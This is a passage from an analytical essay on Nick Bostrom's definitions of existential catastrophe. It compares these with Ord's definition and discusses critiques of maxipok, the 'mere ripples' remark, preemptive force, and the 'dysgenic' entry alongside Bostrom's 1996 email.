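An imagined case can show whether the change of words makes a difference. A hundred million people live with the technology of about 1800. They are healthy, govern themselves fairly, and spend their evenings making music. They know their ancestors had computers, but they don't want computers and could no longer build them. Their way of life lasts until the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable.

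This society is a crunch under the 2002 scheme and a case of permanent stagnation under the 2013 scheme. Both schemes count it as an existential catastrophe, and its people's happiness doesn't affect either classification.

Other societies are classified differently under the 2002 and 2013 schemes. Suppose people develop every technology that is physically possible but choose to keep their ordinary bodies and minds and to die at about eighty. Under the 2002 scheme this is a crunch, because they never become posthuman. Under the 2013 scheme it can't be stagnation, because they have reached technological maturity, so it is a disaster only if their choice makes the result irredeemably flawed.

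If people lived for ten thousand years and were far more intelligent than anybody today, but their technology stopped well short of what is possible, the 2002 classification would count them as posthuman. They would have escaped a crunch, though their future might still be a shriek. Under the 2013 classification, they would have stagnated. So "technological maturity" isn't merely another name for posthumanity, because it refers to what a civilisation can do rather than what its members have become.

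Bostrom did not drop the older idea, however. In a passage of the 2013 paper that Cremer and Kemp quote, he writes that permanently ruling out any such transformation of human biology "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". The society of unenhanced people could therefore count as a disaster again. The "may" is a concession, because in 2002 a permanent failure to become posthuman was a disaster by definition.

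His argument for keeping humanity's options open also gives people who aren't transhumanists a reason to want technological maturity, since advanced technology provides options. A monk who wants no machines for himself could accept this argument, but only if technological progress left room for monasteries. It might not, because some ways of life disappear when the society around them changes.

A more practical reason to regret a permanent loss of technology is that people would probably need technology to survive. At the rate of impacts Bostrom cites, about 2,000 bodies at least a kilometre across would hit the Earth in a billion years, and some would be much larger. People with the technology of 1800 couldn't divert any of them, so in reality their happy society would probably not last. But survival requires far less than the maximum level of technology. The argument also doesn't settle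 Cremer and Kemp's example, because their peaceful world could keep today's technology.

### Ord's definition

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defines an existential risk as a risk that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", through extinction, a collapse without recovery or a permanent dystopia. His definition mentions neither posthumanity nor technological maturity, and it doesn't specify what that potential is. He wants humanity first to reduce the risks to a very low level and then to discuss its goals patiently in what he calls the Long Reflection.

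Cremer and Kemp object that people can't protect their potential before they know what it is. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because someone can see that a library fire is a disaster without having decided which books to read. Cremer and Kemp also accept that an asteroid could remove many plausibly good options at once.

Their objection is stronger where safety itself requires a choice between values. They point to another of Bostrom's papers, "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which discusses surveilling everyone to stop individuals from using very destructive technologies. Some people would see this as protecting humanity's potential, and others as destroying much of it. People can't leave this disagreement to the Long Reflection, because they have to decide about the surveillance first.

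Cremer and Kemp also doubt that Ord's definition is as neutral as it looks. Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an unrecovered collapse, and his last chapter dwells on settling space. They prefer Bostrom's openness in one respect, because readers can more easily reject values that an author states.

The society with the technology of 1800 shows that Ord's wording leaves readers to decide what humanity's potential includes. These people have lost nearly all of it if it includes billions of years among the stars, but much less if human life at its best is mostly a matter of love, music and fair government. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys other possible definitions, including those that measure the loss of expected value instead of potential. Applying these to the society also requires first deciding how good its life is compared with the alternatives.

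For this reason, Cremer and Kemp want scholars to study how humanity might die out separately from which futures are worth having. This separation would help prevent misunderstandings. Journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe as the chance of human extinction.

### Maxipok and what it assumes

Bostrom's classification also affects what he thinks people should do. Near the end of the 2002 paper he proposes a rule of thumb he calls maxipok: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is one that avoids existential disaster. He offers the rule as a guide to priorities and grants that there are other moral aims, but he worries that without it people will waste their efforts on "feel-good projects".

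He contrasts maxipok with maximin, the rule that one should choose the action with the best worst-case outcome. Suppose a government can spend its money on either preventing nuclear war or throwing a party. The worst case is extinction either way, because a collapse of empty space that began in a distant galaxy could destroy the Earth tomorrow. Under maximin, the government should throw the party, since that would at least make the last day more enjoyable. Under maxipok, it should prevent the war, because that makes a good outcome more likely even though nobody can guarantee one.

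Bostrom wins this comparison easily, but his rule uses "okay" in an unusual sense. Schuster and Woods write, "To just be okay is not okay." One policy might carry a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies and a 90 per cent chance of a flourishing posthuman civilisation. Another might carry no risk of extinction, an 80 per cent chance of the same civilisation, and a 20 per cent chance that humanity stays forever in a contented world without advanced technology.

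Maxipok favours the first policy, which has a 90 per cent chance of an okay outcome, over the second, which has an 80 per cent chance. Bostrom's definition doesn't make extinction and the contented world equally bad, but maxipok gives them the same weight because neither counts as okay. For anyone who does count the contented world as okay, the same rule favours the second policy, by 100 per cent to 90. So how transhumanist maxipok is depends entirely on which outcomes one counts as disasters.

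The rule also depends on a forecast of how long humanity will survive. Bostrom thinks that reducing existential risk should dominate because the loss would be so enormous, but the loss is that large only if humanity is likely to survive for a long time. *Summary: High risk, low reward* illustrates this with a simple model. If every century is worth *v* and carries the same risk *r* of extinction, the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Removing this century's risk raises that to *v*/*r*, so the gain is *v*, the value of one century, whatever the value of *r*.

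With a 20 per cent risk per century, for instance, humanity can expect the equivalent of four more centuries, and removing this century's risk makes it five. With a 1 per cent risk, the figure rises from 99 to 100. The gain is astronomical only if one expects later centuries to be much safer. If the risk is 20 per cent now but only 0.1 per cent per century afterwards, removing this century's risk adds about 200 centuries. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that humanity might be approaching a "critical phase", which suggests that he expected such a fall in risk, but that expectation needs its own evidence.

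In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi criticize the rule on different grounds. They share Bostrom's concern for the distant future but deny that people with this concern should make reducing existential risk their only priority. They argue that doing so would make sense if nearly all likely futures were either extremely good or close to worthless. In *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper published by Forethought, they say that values, institutions and the distribution of power could become locked in during the coming century, and that people could influence which ones do.

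Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has a 90 per cent chance of an okay future, and that this future would be half as good as the best possible one. Raising the chance to 91 per cent would increase the expected value from 45 to 45.5 per cent of the maximum. Better institutions that made the okay future 60 per cent as good as the best would instead increase it to 54 per cent. Someone following maxipok would choose the extra percentage point of safety, even though the better institutions would add eighteen times as much expected value.

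In the EA Forum discussion of *Against Maxipok*, a commenter replied that most lock-ins with predictable long-term effects would leave the future less than 10 per cent as good as it could have been. They would then be existential catastrophes themselves, and preventing them would already be part of following maxipok. This fits the 2002 paper, in which Bostrom lists an intolerant world government among the shrieks. But the reply doesn't cover a lock-in that halves the value of the future, and the commenter allowed that there could be exceptions. Including more kinds of mediocre future in the definition would require more agreement about what makes a future good.

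A comment in the thread also noted that the paper replaces Bostrom's principle with a more precise one. This defence of Bostrom is fair because he offered a "prima facie suggestion", whereas MacAskill and Assadi refute a strict rule.

Another recent critic, the science writer Adam Becker, argues that tiny changes in estimated probabilities lead longtermists to very different policies, according to a forum summary of his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. This problem affects maxipok somewhat less than a calculation with 10⁵² lives, because maxipok only requires a judgment about which policy is safer. But when two policies are nearly equally safe, a small error is enough to reverse the answer.

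### "Mere ripples"

The 2002 paper lists past disasters, including both world wars, smallpox, the Black Death and AIDS. In its most notorious sentence, Bostrom writes that these events were tragic for the people immediately affected, but that from the perspective of humankind as a whole even the worst were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He argues that they have not significantly changed the total amount of human suffering or happiness, or determined the species' long-term fate.

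Schuster and Woods find this callous and think it leads to a mistake about genocide. People who commit genocide want to permanently remove some ways of being human from the Earth. Schuster and Woods argue that this permanently limits humanity's potential, so genocide meets Bostrom's own definition of an existential risk. They also cite the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who points out that Indigenous peoples have already endured much of what others dread from climate change, such as ecosystem collapse and forced relocation.

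Schuster and Woods suspect that Bostrom overlooked this history because he searched for the wrong words. In 2013 he complained that a database held far more papers on dung beetles than on human extinction. They repeated the search in March 2020 and found 2,103 papers on dung beetles and 100 on human extinction, but 7,166 on genocide.

Their claim that only an event with no survivors could count as existential is wrong, because crunches and shrieks both have survivors. Bostrom also classes genocide as terminal for its victims and gives the destruction of several Native American nations as an example. So he can distinguish the end of a people from the end of humanity without thinking the first unimportant.

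The sentence about ripples is harder to defend because it goes beyond classification. Bostrom cites nothing for the claim about total suffering. Cremer and Kemp say that whether a single catastrophe can change humanity's course is one of the great unanswered questions of history, and they note that forecasters struggle to predict economic output even a year ahead. Bostrom's own paper contains a counterexample in the Second World War, which is on his list of ripples. The war produced the atomic bomb, and he dates the first man-made existential risk to the first atomic explosion.

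The concept doesn't depend much on transhumanism. Even a world war looks small to anyone who measures it against the total happiness of all people in all ages, whether or not those people become posthuman.

### Preemptive force

Critics have also attacked Bostrom's defence of preemptive strikes against states that refuse to control self-copying nanomachines. He argues that a decision to develop such a technology without enough regulation "must be interpreted as an act of aggression", even if the state has attacked nobody. But he wants intervening states to use no more force than necessary, and he thinks it may be right to compensate the country's people, most of whom will have had little say in what their leaders did.

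Bostrom wanted the public to accept this reasoning in advance. Democracies rarely use force before they have seen what is at stake, and in this case the first demonstration of the danger could kill everyone.

Schuster and Woods compare the argument to familiar justifications for preemptive war. They imagine several powers that each announce a different emergency and claim the right to strike first. The people who acted to prevent a disaster could then become a danger to everyone else.

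The argument for force is strong in Bostrom's hypothetical case because he stipulates that failure to act would very probably lead to an existential catastrophe. A real government could only estimate that probability. In March 2003, a year after the paper appeared, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that inspectors never found.

The danger grows when someone combines the argument with very large numbers. Bostrom's 2013 figure is 10¹⁶ future lives, so a one-in-a-million chance of losing them is equivalent to ten billion deaths, more than the number of people now alive. By that arithmetic, a slight suspicion could seem to justify almost any war. Bostrom doesn't draw this conclusion, and his requirement of a high probability rules it out. But that requirement doesn't follow from the arithmetic and has to come from a separate moral principle, such as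 a presumption against killing people for what they might do.

### Too cautious for a transhumanist

The sociologist Steve Fuller, who is sympathetic to transhumanism, had the opposite complaint. In a 2015 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he called Bostrom's conception of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because it treats risk only as a threat. Fuller prefers a "proactionary" attitude of looking for the opportunities in radical change.

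Fuller's model is Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist who planned for life after a thermonuclear war. Fuller thinks that such planning encouraged useful innovations, possibly including the internet, even though the war never came. He also thinks that a catastrophe is much more likely to kill many people than to kill everyone, and that it therefore makes sense to prepare for life afterwards.

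This is good advice about catastrophes with survivors, but it says little about extinction, which leaves nobody to take the opportunity. Fuller's more interesting observation is that people often come to want the world they expect to get, so a later generation may approve of a transformation that its grandparents would have hated. If he is right, the approval of the people living in a shriek doesn't show that nothing went wrong. The same applies to the happy people with the technology of 1800, who may have learned not to want what they can't have.

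In a later essay, Fuller wrote that the worry about existential risks had revived the precautionary principle. Bostrom accepted only a weak form of that principle. In a footnote to the 2002 paper, he says its core wisdom is that people must act on their best estimate of a risk, and warns that stronger versions easily become simplistic. He also wanted to speed up several technologies, including superintelligence. But Fuller's complaint shows that a transhumanist can reject the concept, just as someone with no interest in transhumanism can accept much of it.

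### The "dysgenic" entry and the 1996 email

Of the entries in the 2002 paper, the third crunch, "dysgenic" pressures, looks worst today. The word comes from eugenics, the movement that sought to improve human heredity by controlling who had children. Bostrom suggests that an advanced civilisation may need a large enough proportion of intellectually talented people, and writes that in some places people with greater intellectual achievements seem to have fewer children. If this continued long enough, he writes, humans might evolve into a less intelligent but more fertile species, which he names *homo philoprogenitus*, "lover of many offspring".

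He then gave reasons not to worry. Scores on intelligence tests had risen dramatically over the previous century, though he said researchers hadn't settled whether this reflected real gains in ability. He also expected that parents would soon be able to choose genes associated with intelligence and health. In any case, he thought human evolution was too slow for any of this to matter.

The entry doesn't mention race or propose that anybody have fewer children. But Bostrom's reply about parents choosing genes is itself transhumanist, and it won't reassure readers who object to genetic selection. It is also odd that he included the entry, since he left supervolcanoes off his list of bangs as too unlikely. By that standard, he should also have left out a danger he expected never to matter.

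In January 2023, critics gained another reason to distrust the concept. Bostrom published an apology for an email he had sent to the Extropians list in 1996, during a discussion of how bluntly people should state their opinions. In the email he had claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. In the apology he repudiated the email and called the slur repulsive, but he left it to others with more relevant knowledge to debate whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups. Many readers thought he should have rejected that idea outright.

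The email makes it reasonable to ask whether similar beliefs lay behind the 2002 entry, but it doesn't establish that they did, since the entry concerns achievement and fertility in general and ends by dismissing the danger. Deleting the entry would not require any other change to the classification.

Bostrom's beliefs are relevant to his ranking of the dangers and his minimum of 25 per cent, because he never shows how he derived them and they rest on his judgment. A reader who thinks that he or his circle judged people badly, or was too easily impressed by speculative technology, has grounds to give those numbers less weight. The concept's transhumanist origin also helps explain why posthumanity appears in three of the four classes, where a philosopher from another tradition might have written about freedom or justice.

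An argument that readers can check for themselves doesn't depend on its author's character in the same way. Astronomers can count asteroids without trusting Bostrom, and the reasons for thinking extinction is bad are the same no matter who gives them. If the peaceful billion-year world is not a disaster, that is because of what life in it would be like, regardless of who wrote the definition.
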